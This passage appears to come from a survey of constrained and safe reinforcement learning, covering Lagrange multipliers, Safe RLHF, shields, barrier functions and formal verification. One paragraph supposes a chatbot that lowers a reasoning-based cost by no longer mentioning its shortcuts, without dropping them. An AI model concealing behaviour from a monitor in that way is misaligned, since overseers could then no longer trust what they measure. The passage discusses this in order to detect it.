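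Some policies met the limit but earned poor rewards. On the inventory problem, all eight algorithms had zero cost, but their rewards ranged from 7,599 to −14,387. On several problems, test results also differed substantially from training results. Ramanujam and colleagues flagged a gap when the two differed both by more than 100 and by more than 30 percent. They found such gaps in cost for P3O and FOCOPS on a maintenance-scheduling problem, and for the multiplier version of SAC on two power-system problems.

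## Applying a cost limit to language model training

Researchers have also applied cost limits to training chatbots. The state is a user's prompt x, the action is the model's whole response y, and the episode ends after that response. One learned model assigns the response a reward R for helpfulness, and another assigns it a cost C for harm. Training maximises average reward while keeping the average cost over all prompts and responses at or below the limit d. The cost is itself an estimate, because harm in a text is a matter of judgement, unlike a robot's collisions, which a simulator can count.

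### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to score well. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost limit. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and went through these steps:

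1. The chatbot writes three to six responses to each prompt. Annotators mark each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives response a a probability of 1/(1 + exp(R_b − R_a)) of beating response b.
3. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way. It also learns from the safe and harmful labels, which push the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of safe ones below it.
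4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the chatbot, dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ. The multiplier λ responds to a moving average of the cost.
5. Researchers search for prompts that still produce harmful responses, add them to the data and repeat the process.

Annotators agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 percent).

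Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Their multiplier update is also unusual:

λ ← λ · exp(αλ × (average cost − d))

Gradient ascent on ln λ keeps the multiplier λ positive without clipping, but λ changes slowly when it is small. With a learning rate of α = 0.04 and a cost 5 units over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but only from 0.1 to 0.102.

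After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on the team's own test prompts, and human judges also found the chatbot more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, since each round also brought new data. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none of the fixed weights improved helpfulness and harmlessness together as well as the adaptive multiplier did. All these results come from a small 2023 model and single-turn conversations.

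### A formula for the best policy

RLHF usually penalises the chatbot for drifting from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, and it makes the chatbot less likely to exploit errors in the reward model. With this penalty, the best policy for any fixed Lagrange multiplier has an exact formula.

Let s(y) = R(x,y) − λC(x,y) be the combined score of a response. Leaving out the constant λd, the chatbot π maximises, for each prompt, the average over its own responses of

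s(y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where π_ref is the reference model. Now define a new policy that multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(s/β):

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(s(y)/β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β ln(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z_λ(x)

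Substituting this for s(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β ln Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π_λ, and its value is β ln Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts and restoring λd gives the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β · average over prompts of ln Z_λ(x)

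As before, D is convex, and its slope is d minus the average cost of the best policy, which here is π_λ. Finding the multiplier therefore means minimizing a function of one variable.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time. The detailed response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the detailed response with odds of exp(2 − 2λ) to 1. If the limit on average cost is −0.5, the policy can give the detailed response at most a quarter of the time, or odds of 1 to 3, so λ must be about 1.55.

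The drift penalty removes ties between policies, as the entropy bonus does for robots. So if some policy is strictly within the cost limit, the policy for the best multiplier meets the limit and is optimal among the policies that do.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to avoid adjusting λ during training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them and estimate Z_λ from the scores. They then find the λ that minimises D(λ) and train the chatbot once with the reward R − λC. They can reuse the scored samples for other limits and other values of β.

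A test of this method on Alpaca-7B used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. For eight required levels of safety, the calculation predicted the trained chatbots' measured safety well, and the chatbots nearly met the requirements. The estimated multiplier stabilized after about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it tended to be too high, especially for strict requirements. A small sample probably contains too few of the very safe responses, so reaching the same average safety takes a larger multiplier.

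The formula describes the best possible policy, which a neural network can only approximate. If the trained chatbot exceeds the cost limit, nothing raises λ, whereas PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising it. Errors in the cost model can also cause a shortfall in true safety, which Huang and colleagues prove is at most proportional to the model's typical error.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) splits the training into two stages. Because exp((R − λC)/β) is the product of exp(R/β) and exp(−λC/β), a developer can first train for helpfulness and then train the resulting model for safety, with a drift penalty of β/λ in the second stage. In theory, the order doesn't matter. A developer who already has a helpful chatbot needs only the second stage.

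### Optimistic updates for chatbots

When λ does change during training, it can oscillate as it does with robots, and the chatbot that users get is the last iterate. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this with optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the last two gradients. They prove that a bound on the distance from the best policy and multiplier shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

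For neural networks, the proof shows only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the best policy. Its size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of a response, which can be extremely small when responses are long. A response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The smallest test has one prompt and two responses. The constraint allows the better response at most 30 percent of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it, so the best policy is the reference model. When the policy and multiplier used the same large step size, the standard method kept oscillating around this solution, while the optimistic method converged to it.

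The experiment on Alpaca-7B used step sizes deliberately chosen to make the standard method unstable. Compared with Safe RLHF, the policy's learning rate was about 5 times as high and the multiplier's was 12 to 50 times as high. The optimistic version ended within the cost limit and scored better than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. This shows that the optimistic version tolerates badly chosen step sizes, but not that it beats a well-tuned standard method. The theorem covers a method that makes both updates optimistic, whereas the experiment extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient and used ordinary PPO for the policy.

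### Training from a fixed set of preferences

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, consider a developer who has a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more. The preferences come from two sources, such as a chatbot's main users and a group that needs protection. The aim is to serve the first group as well as possible while keeping the second group's average reward above a minimum. Their method estimates a reward function for each source, then uses the formula above to search for the multiplier.

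The estimate for the protected group may be wrong by up to ε, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The cautious version of the method therefore raises the required minimum by ε. It then finds the multiplier by bisection, halving the range of candidates at each step and keeping the end that meets the stricter requirement. The resulting policy meets the original requirement with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the method can't certify that any policy meets the stricter requirement, it stops and reports this.

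The guarantee holds only if each reward is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons cover those features well enough to identify the weights. It also requires exact averages over all prompts and responses, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text. It applies only to the average over a known set of prompts.

Latham and Moharrami tested a simpler version on about 74,000 comparisons, where the policy only had to choose between two existing responses to each prompt. They reversed Safe RLHF's setup by maximising safety while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. The reference policy's helpfulness score was −0.8867. The trained policy scored −0.6479 on the training data, just below the minimum, and −0.6287 on about 7,000 test examples, above it. The safety score on the training data rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores come from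 the estimated reward functions, so they don't show whether people would have found the chosen responses safer. The test also used a step-size rule and an averaged multiplier that the theorems don't cover.

A minimum score like −0.6473 has no meaning if the scores are learned only from comparisons. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged but could turn a failing policy into a passing one. Safe RLHF uses its safe and harmful labels to set the zero point. Huang and colleagues instead require a fixed improvement over the reference model, which doesn't change when all the scores shift equally.

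### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

An average over prompts lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. Making a polite refusal even safer also lowers the average, but it doesn't prevent any harm. Negative costs make this problem worse than in the robot benchmarks, where a safe episode has a cost of zero and can't cancel out the cost of a harmful one.

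Peng and colleagues also started training from a chatbot whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost didn't make it safer, because λ increases only when the average cost is over the limit.

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so every safe response has a cost of zero, however safe it is. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if practically every response is safe. In each batch, RePO trains the language model for helpfulness alone on responses that the cost model scores as safe, and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on the others.

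The rectified cost can't be negative, so no policy is strictly feasible and Slater's condition fails, as it did for robots with a cost limit of zero. RePO's λ is therefore a penalty weight that never decreases, and Peng and colleagues cap it.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe responses according to the cost model | Safe responses according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
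| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama3.2-3B chatbot trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 units below the limit, but the cost model still classified nearly a quarter of its responses as unsafe. With RePO, less than a tenth of responses were classified as unsafe. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score slightly above the starting model's, while Safe RLHF lowered it. GPT-4 classified far more responses as unsafe for both methods, partly because it evaluated responses to a different set of prompts.

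RePO still gives no guarantee for any single response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other replacements for the plain average limit: a limit that must hold with high confidence and a limit on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the chatbot writes. A later section covers gates that check fine-tuning steps before accepting them.

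### A limit on the measured cost only

All these methods limit the cost that a model or a rule assigns, which may differ from the actual harm. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model's safety label differed from the annotators' in roughly 15 percent of test cases. Training can make such errors matter more, because it favours helpful responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. The same bias arises with a robot's cost critic, but the robot's designer can run new episodes and add up the true costs. The equivalent check for a chatbot is to have people judge new responses.

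A chatbot could also learn to hide the behaviour that the cost is meant to measure. Suppose the cost counts the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The chatbot could lower this cost by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In the second case, the measured cost would fall below the limit and λ would fall too, reducing the penalty on any shortcuts it still mentioned. To detect this, a developer needs a second measure of cost that isn't used in training, such as inspecting the chatbot's actions.

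## Checking each action with a safety oracle

A multiplier usually affects an agent's behaviour only through training. Once the finished policy is in use, nothing stops it from taking a harmful action. A safety oracle, a procedure that tests whether a state, an action or a policy is safe, can add that protection. When the oracle tests actions, each step works like this:

1. The policy observes the state and proposes an action.
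2. The oracle predicts where the action would lead.
3. If the result is safe, the agent carries out the action. If not, the oracle substitutes a safe one.

Engineers call such an oracle a shield or a safety filter. It has to look further ahead than the next state and reject any action that makes a later failure unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge.

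### Shields computed from a rule and a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment to compute a shield before training. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or what must happen next. The model must allow for everything the real environment could do.

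In one of their examples, an agent operates the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. For closing, this rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

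where G means "always" and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment picks the water flows and the controller picks the valve position. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

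The game for the tank has 602 states. Opening the valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. The model doesn't need to include energy use, which the agent learns about by trial and error.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the tank. The shielded agents never broke their rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones.

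The guarantee depends on the model. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve with 93 litres in the tank could make it overflow. A model that allowed for 10 litres a second would be safer, but the shield would forbid opening the valve whenever the tank held more than 69 litres.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace the known model with a range of transition probabilities estimated from samples. Their shield allows only policies that satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst case in that range. The guarantee holds in the real environment if the true transition probabilities lie within the range, which the sampling method ensures with high confidence.

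### Control barrier functions

Robots with continuous positions and speeds often use a control barrier function h, which gives each state a safety margin. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every action u to satisfy

ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the margin's rate of change and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but at the edge it may not shrink at all. For an agent that acts in discrete steps, the usual equivalent is

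h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

with ρ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay out of the square, which begins 2 metres ahead, and h is the distance to it in metres. The robot sets its speed every half second, and ρ is 0.8. The policy proposes 1.5 metres per second, which would reduce the distance to 1.25 metres, but the rule requires at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 metres. The filter substitutes the nearest speed that satisfies the rule, 0.8 metres per second. At the next step the distance is 1.6 metres and the top speed is 0.64 metres per second. The robot keeps slowing down and never enters the square.

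When an action has several components, the filter finds the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller obeying the continuous-time rule keeps the system in the safe set and returns it there if noise pushes it out.

The designer has to supply h and a model of how actions change it. Distance alone is a poor choice of h for a robot that can't stop instantly. At 3 metres per second, a robot that can slow by 2 metres per second each second needs 2.25 metres to stop. If the square is 2 metres away, no action can keep the robot out of it. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the square gives a margin of −0.25 metres, which correctly marks the state as unsafe.

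A filter can keep a robot safe but still prevent it from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that filtering can make a system circle endlessly, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot whose target is directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of it, because stopping is the smallest safe change to driving forwards. To address this, they propose optimising the controller and the filter together.

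### Backup controllers and learned safety critics

Run-time assurance pairs the policy with a backup controller, usually a simple one that engineers understand well. A monitor predicts the result of each proposed action and switches control to the backup if that result would violate a safety threshold. This requires a model to make the predictions and a backup that can recover from any state in which it might take over.

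When no model is available, the filter can use a safety critic, which is a cost critic used to block any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Its errors let unsafe actions through or block safe ones. If the threshold is a 10 percent risk and the critic's estimates are 20 percent below the true risk, an action with a true risk of 12 percent is estimated at 9.6 percent and passes.

Training can make this worse by steering the policy towards rewarding actions whose risk the critic underestimates, which is the selection effect that Wu and colleagues found. A filter that blocks most harmful actions also leaves the critic with few new examples of harm to learn from. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list as a related open problem whether a learned safety certificate stays valid despite approximation errors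 and unfamiliar states.

### What the policy learns from a replaced action

After a replacement, the reward comes from a different action than the one the policy proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this mismatch in one version of their shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For the version that corrects the agent's choice afterwards, they consider two ways to update the agent. The agent can credit the proposed action with the reward it received, but then it may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. It can instead record a punishment for the proposed action, which discourages unsafe proposals. Neither option guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

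Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training with a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm stays the same and receives only the proposed action and its result. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy network and computes gradients through it during training.

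Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. For A2C, a simpler relative of PPO whose critic estimates the value of states rather than individual actions, the updates are also identical, though the proof doesn't cover PPO itself. The approaches differ for algorithms such as TD3, which trains a deterministic policy with a critic that estimates the value of actions.

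The difference comes from what they call action aliasing, in which the filter turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. When the delivery robot is 2 metres from the square, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 3 metres per second all become 0.8 and earn the same reward. Suppose the best speed is actually 0.5. A policy that proposes 1.5 gets no sign that it should slow down:

- With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives every speed above 0.8 the same value, so its slope there is zero.
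- With the filter in the policy, the filter's output doesn't change when the proposal does, so the gradient through it is zero.

In practice, a critic is never perfectly accurate and may still have a useful slope, whereas the gradient through the filter is exactly zero. This may explain why TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on three of four tasks. The results were similar on the fourth, balancing a pendulum.

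A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1 and an executed speed of 0.8 metres per second, a proposal of 1.5 loses 0.49 and a proposal of 1 loses 0.04, so training favours slower proposals. When the filter is part of the policy, the penalty needs its own critic or an extra term in the training objective. With the better of these two additions, a filter in the policy matched or beat a penalised filter in the environment on every task, but took several times as much computation. The penalty weight needs tuning, and large values severely reduced performance on the pendulum when the filter was in the environment.

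*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier filter and a safety reward during training so that the robot can run without the filter afterwards. A humanoid robot trained this way in simulation climbed real stairs and avoided real obstacles without the filter. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but the evidence for its safety then comes from tests rather than a proof.

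### An override compared with a multiplier

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by using the same safety test either to override actions or as a cost with a Lagrange multiplier. The agents had to balance a pendulum, a cart-pole (a pole hinged to a moving cart) and a planar quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane). At each decision, the agent chose an action and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 seconds for the pendulum and 0.32 seconds for the others. Longer intervals earned more reward because they needed less communication, but they delayed the next correction.

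The test uses a linearised model, which approximates the dynamics near the balance point, to predict the tilt at the next decision:

q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

Here q is the current tilt, q̇ its rate of change, q̈ its predicted acceleration and τ the chosen interval. The action fails if the predicted tilt is over a threshold (8.6° for the pendulum). Suppose the pendulum is tilted by 5°, is falling at 10° per second and would accelerate by 20° per second squared. Holding the action for 0.4 seconds gives a predicted tilt of 10.6°, which fails. Holding it for 0.2 seconds gives 7.4°, which passes.

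In the override version, a backup controller replaced any action that failed with its own, which it held for the shortest interval. In the multiplier version, the agent carried out the failed action and received a penalty of λ. The multiplier rose whenever more than 1 percent of actions failed. Both versions used DQN, a replay-based algorithm for choosing from a fixed list of actions, and trained for a million steps with each of three seeds. Haroon and colleagues then ran 100 test episodes per seed and measured the share of timesteps in which the actual tilt was over the threshold.

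| System | Multiplier, best checkpoint | Multiplier, end of training | Override | Average interval at best checkpoint: multiplier, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0% | 0.304 s, 0.385 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0% | 0.149 s, 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0% | 0.188 s, 0.281 s |

The override agents were at least as safe as the multiplier agents on every system and achieved longer intervals. But they had the large advantage of a backup controller, which engineers had derived from the linearised dynamics and which could keep all three systems stable by itself at the shortest interval. The multiplier agents received the same prediction only as a training cost and had to learn to recover. The override agents also lost 100 points of reward for each replaced action, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the override.

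The multiplier agents also failed to meet their limit. On the quadrotor, 35 percent of decisions at the best checkpoint failed the test, compared with a target of 1 percent. The high violation rate therefore reflects unsuccessful training, and doesn't show how often a policy that met the limit would exceed the threshold. Results at the end of training also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the three pendulum seeds. Both versions used SAC on a harder quadrotor with 12 state variables. Neither had any violations there and their intervals were almost equal, but this test used only one seed.

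The violation rates also mean different things on different systems. The quadrotor's threshold was 9.6°, but an episode ended only at 30°, so a violation was not necessarily a crash. The cart-pole's episodes ended at the threshold itself, so each failed episode added very few violating timesteps. Many episodes ended early even though the violation rate was only 0.26 percent.

Haroon and colleagues prove that each backup action reduces a combined measure of tilt, speed and other errors in the linearised model. They acknowledge that the tilt alone can still grow briefly, so the override's zeros also depend on what happened in the tests, although they describe them as true "by construction".

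The backup took over more often when the model was wrong. When the pendulum was 30 percent lighter than in the model, the backup took over on 30 percent of decisions. Under a constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, it took over on 89 percent, and the average interval fell from 0.39 to 0.08 seconds. Every episode still ran to completion.

### Oracles don't manage a budget

An oracle limits which states the agent can enter, but it doesn't by itself determine the best use of a cumulative cost allowance. It can keep the delivery robot out of the square or let it cross on every trip, but the best policy crosses on one trip in four.

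An oracle that tracks accumulated cost can enforce a limit on the total. In the earlier example of ten trips a day on a cost budget of 10, it can block the short route after two uses, but it doesn't choose which two trips should be short. Suppose the short route earns 20 instead of 10 on each of the last two trips. A robot that takes it on the first two trips earns 68, while one that waits for the last two earns 88. A multiplier of 2 would make the robot wait, because the short route would then be worth 2 on an ordinary trip and 12 on each of the last two, compared with 6 for the long route. A policy that sees its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, could also learn to wait.

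Using a multiplier and an oracle together creates a further problem during training. If the oracle blocks every costly action, the measured cost falls below the limit and λ drops towards zero. Nothing then discourages the policy from proposing those actions, so it is unsafe without the oracle. To prevent this, the designer can count the cost of the actions the policy proposes as well as the ones it carries out.

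## Checking a whole policy by proof before accepting it

A verification gate checks a whole policy before anyone uses it, whereas a shield checks each action for as long as the agent runs. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, defines a verification gate as one that tries to construct a mathematical proof that the policy is safe, accepts the policy if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. The gate is sound if every policy it accepts is safe. A sound gate may still reject many safe policies, because a rejection means only that the proof failed.

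Most of these proofs show that something never happens, which is a stricter requirement than a limit on average cost. A check that forbids crossing the square would reject the delivery robot's best policy, which crosses it on one trip in four.

Some proofs cover one network on every input in a range, such as all sensor readings within a given error, which suits a finished policy. Others start from a safe network and cover every network whose parameters are close to it. These suit a policy that is still changing, because the acceptance check only has to confirm that each update stays inside the region the proof covers.

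### Proving what one network can do

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The robot's policy network scores the actions "forward", "left" and "right". The sensor readings contain a bounded error, and the proof has to show that "forward" does not get the highest score for any reading within that bound.

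One way to check a policy by proof is to search for a counterexample. A solver encodes the network and the violation as logical constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the designer has a concrete failure to study. If it proves that none exists, the policy passes. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

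Reachability analysis instead computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Suppose a robot's sensor puts the distance to an obstacle, x, between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. One hidden unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the robot's speed is the first minus the second, which always equals x. Interval arithmetic bounds the first unit between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. It ignores the fact that both depend on the same x, so it bounds the speed between 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. If the speed must stay below 1.25, the proof fails, although the true speed never exceeds 1.1.

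Splitting the input range at x = 1 makes the proof succeed, with upper bounds of 1.1 and 1.2 for the two halves. Modern verifiers split ranges automatically and use tighter bounds than plain intervals, but the number of pieces can still grow exponentially.

A proof about single decisions doesn't cover a whole episode. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up. A proof over many steps needs a model of the environment. The verifier computes a set containing every state the agent could be in after one step, feeds that set back into the policy and repeats. Any slack in one set carries over to the next, so the bounds get looser as the episode goes on. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early attempts to verify neural networks this way often had large errors of this kind.

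### Verification after constrained training

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a multiplier with a check on the finished policy. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight obstacles. Their method, VIA, uses the multiplier to limit CVaR, which here is the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes.

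After training, a reachability tool called POLAR bounded the speeds and turning rates that the policy could choose if each input was off by up to 0.01. For each state along the test trajectories, the researchers took nine combinations of speed and turning rate from these bounds and simulated the robot's motion until its next decision. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision. The safety rate is the share of states that passed.

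| Method | Average cost | Episodes with a collision | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no cost limit | not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.52 | 36.0% | 94.3% |
| RCPO | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest cost but a lower safety rate than VIA, so He and colleagues conclude that verification reveals risks that average cost does not. The evidence is weak, because the standard deviation of each method's cost was about 1.5, far more than the difference between the two costs. The safety rate is also a poor guide to collisions. TD3 with no cost limit had a higher safety rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often.

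On a physical robot, VIA's collision rate rose to 8 percent over 500 trials, while its safety rate stayed at 99 percent. The two rates differ because one bad state is enough for a collision but lowers the safety rate of a 100-state path by only one percentage point. The proof covers only the bounds on the robot's actions. The collision check samples nine actions and relies on a simple motion model, and He and colleagues state that this check doesn't prove the safety of the robot's actual motion. POLAR needs compact networks, so the policy network's hidden layers had to be limited to 26 units.

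### VESPA: training on the cases where the proof fails

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) makes verification easier by using a decision tree as the policy. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf gives one action. The verifier starts with a box that contains all starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that the policy takes the same action everywhere in a piece. It then uses a model of the environment to move each piece forward one time step, and repeats both steps.

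Suppose a robot starts between 1 and 3 metres from the square. Under its decision tree, it drives forward 1 metre if it is more than 2 metres away and stops otherwise. If it starts between 2 and 3 metres away, it moves to between 1 and 2 metres away. If it starts between 1 and 2 metres away, it stays where it is. After the first step the robot no longer moves, so it never gets closer than 1 metre.

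If a box reaches an unsafe state, VESPA traces the box back to an earlier region where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure. It then fine-tunes the tree with PPO, starting half the episodes in such regions, and verifies the new tree.

In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and "safe" means reaching the goal within 200 steps. None of the 12 original policies passed. VESPA produced a policy with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without the traced-back regions did so in 46, so most of the successes didn't depend on them.

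CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps, was harder. The average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with the traced-back regions, and to at least 85.2 without them. No run reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of a possible 500.

König and colleagues also found that policies with high returns can still fail in rare cases. They tried to verify six CartPole policies with near-perfect returns, and none passed verification for all 200 steps. For one policy, 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure before step 200. A test of 1,000 episodes would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

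A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the boxes may include states the agent can't reach. This was rare on MountainCar, where 98.6 percent of the starting regions without a proof contained a real episode that missed the goal. A successful proof holds only for the model, so the designer has to know how the environment behaves. Both test environments are deterministic and have at most four state variables.

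### SafeAdapt: updates that stay in a certified region

A policy that is safe on one task may stop being safe on it after training on another. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) proposes a method, SafeAdapt, that prevents this by computing a box around the original parameters in which every policy is provably safe on the first task. The method then trains the policy on the second task with ordinary PPO, but clips every parameter back into the box after each update.

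The designer has to label the unsafe actions in each state. The finished policy must always take its most probable action, so the proof has to show that this action is safe. In a state with k safe actions, it is enough to show that their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75 percent.

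Interval bound propagation, using intervals for the parameters instead of the inputs, gives a lower bound on this total that holds everywhere in the box. The algorithm searches for the largest box whose bound stays above the threshold in every state that has an unsafe action.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained agents on one layout, retrained them on a second and then tested them on the first. Only 10 percent of the agents' paths on the first layout were still safe after retraining with ordinary PPO, compared with 60 percent with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the first task, and 100 percent with SafeAdapt. Agents retrained with any of the three methods always reached the goal on the second layout, but when the test was run on a larger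 grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the second layout.

The guarantee covers only the first task, so the agent may still fall into holes while it learns the second. The box may also contain no policy that does well on the second task. The proof requires a finite list of states, and it excludes policies that choose actions at random, such as the delivery robot's best policy.

### Formal rules turned into costs

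A designer can also state a rule formally without proving that the policy obeys it. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write rules such as "stop at a red light until it turns green" in temporal logic, the language Alshiekh and colleagues used for their shield. Their algorithm, PPO-LTL, converts each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks events and detects violations. The policy receives the automaton's state as an extra input. Each violation adds a cost, and Lagrange multipliers weight these costs as in other Lagrangian methods.

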